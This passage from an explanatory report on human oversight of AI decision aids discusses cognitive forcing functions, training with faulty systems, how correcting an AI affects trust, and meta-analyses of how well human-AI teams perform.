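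The study also measured ratings, not reliance, so it cannot show whether anyone would have rejected a wrong prediction. A warning about distorted images is also hard to apply, because a person who sees one photograph of a mole can't tell whether the AI would have changed its answer if the photograph had been a little brighter. Software could test this for each image and report the result, so the person would know whether the warning applied to that photograph.

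### Making the operator decide first

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts an operator who would otherwise accept the system's answer straight away. She may have to record her own answer before she sees the system's, or consider why the system might be wrong. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective ones frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

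Deciding first can help because the operator's answer is then a second opinion that the system has not influenced. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an operator working alone is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 cases, which include 8 of the AI's 10 errors. If the operator records her own answers first, she can identify those 26 cases and review them.

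She should not always keep her own answer when they disagree, because the AI is right in 18 of those 26 cases, and the team would get 80 cases right instead of 90. If she and the AI find the same cases difficult, they will make more of the same mistakes, and fewer of the AI's errors will show up as disagreements.

The main drawback is that the operator has to decide all 100 cases herself, so the AI may improve her work but will not save her time. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an LLM that implied its answer without stating it led people to rely on themselves more appropriately, but they needed significantly more time. Radiologists may have another reason to accept the extra time, since mock jurors were less likely to fault a radiologist who had first read the scan without the AI.

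Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that an AI's recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. An irritated operator may also enter any answer just to see the AI's, in which case the measure adds a step without producing a second opinion.

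A hospital could limit both the delay and the irritation by requiring a first answer only for the kinds of cases the AI often gets wrong. In the earlier example, those would be the 100 poor images out of every 1,000. The hospital would need to know which kinds of cases those are, so a forcing function works best alongside figures for similar cases.

### Practising with a system that fails

Training can also teach operators about a system's failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people operate a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed its faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. However, the training was not enough to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

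More thorough checking is promising but does not meet the standard by itself, because operators also have to act on what they find. An operator may check the right gauge, see that it contradicts the aid, and still believe the aid.

Which failures trainees see probably matters as much as whether they see any. Patriot trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003, which teaches them what a particular kind of error looks like. A radiologist whose trainer gave her wrong answers at random in one case out of five, when the real rate is 0.3%, might learn only to distrust everything.

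Correcting a system's errors can lower people's trust in it even when doing so reveals nothing new about the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, asked people to review a simulated system that located objects in photographs. Some only said whether each result was right, while others also corrected the boxes the system had drawn around objects. Those who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. Whether they believed the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

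The system's accuracy stayed the same, yet participants in every group thought it was getting worse. In two further experiments, people reviewed a system that sorted texts by topic, and some of them adjusted its list of the most relevant words. Adjusting the list did not lower trust, and people thought the system was improving, though its accuracy again stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since a box around an object is right or wrong, while the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. A hospital that asks radiologists to redraw the AI's outlines of tumours may therefore lower their trust in it for reasons unrelated to how well it finds tumours.

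### What the human check adds overall

Even with a good display, an operator and a system may do worse together than one of them alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 effects from experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

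In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of which are new. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people working alone. Only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

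Both results can hold at once. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and an operator alone is right in 80. Working with the AI, she corrects four of its ten errors but overturns eight of its right answers, so together they get 86 right, more than she would alone but fewer than the AI would alone.

This is a serious challenge to adding a human check just to raise average accuracy. But the comparison is demanding, because the researchers identify the better performer from the results, whereas a hospital has to guess beforehand, and because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. The effects also varied widely across experiments. And average performance doesn't capture some of the purposes of a check, such as preventing the few errors that would do the most harm or noticing that a system has got worse.

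In the 2026 analysis, combinations also did better when the person and the AI divided the work. That fits the earlier example of an operator who leaves most images to the AI and checks only the poor ones. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory, because the studies with divided work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

In another of these comparisons, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but a larger gain over working alone does not show that their trust was better calibrated. When the AI performs better than the operator, an aid that only raises trust can still raise scores. The operator who got 86 cases right with the AI would have got 90 if an explanation had persuaded her to accept all its answers, including the wrong ones.

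AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each of three stages, so errors may remain, though the overall pattern matches that of their 2024 study.

### Volunteers, practitioners and months of use

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from people who do not do the task for a living. The income and skin-lesion studies used online volunteers, and of the experiments described above, only the nurse-scheduling study clearly tested a measure on practitioners. The 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed show the same imbalance. They included 40 online studies, nearly all with participants from crowdsourcing platforms, and 61 laboratory studies, only eight of which explicitly recruited experts.

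Results from volunteers may be too pessimistic. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people from crowdsourcing platforms tended to gain less from AI than other participants. An expert can also make better use of a low confidence score, because she has the skill to work out the answer herself. But experts can still misplace their trust, as the physicians who relied on worthless labels did.

None of the experiments on these measures followed operators through months of ordinary work. The income study typically took about 15 minutes and the skin-lesion study about 34. The meta-analysis's estimates also do not cover long-term effects such as learning or the loss of skill. Airports have years of records on how well screeners detect planted threats, but those records do not show whether planting threats improves screeners' detection.

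Operators' calibration could improve or worsen with time. An operator who learns the outcomes of her cases may gradually discover how reliable a 70% confidence score is, or she may stop reading the score. Anthropic's testers were less likely to catch a dangerous command late in a session than early on. A display that volunteers read carefully for 15 minutes could lose its effect on a radiologist well before she has read a thousand images.
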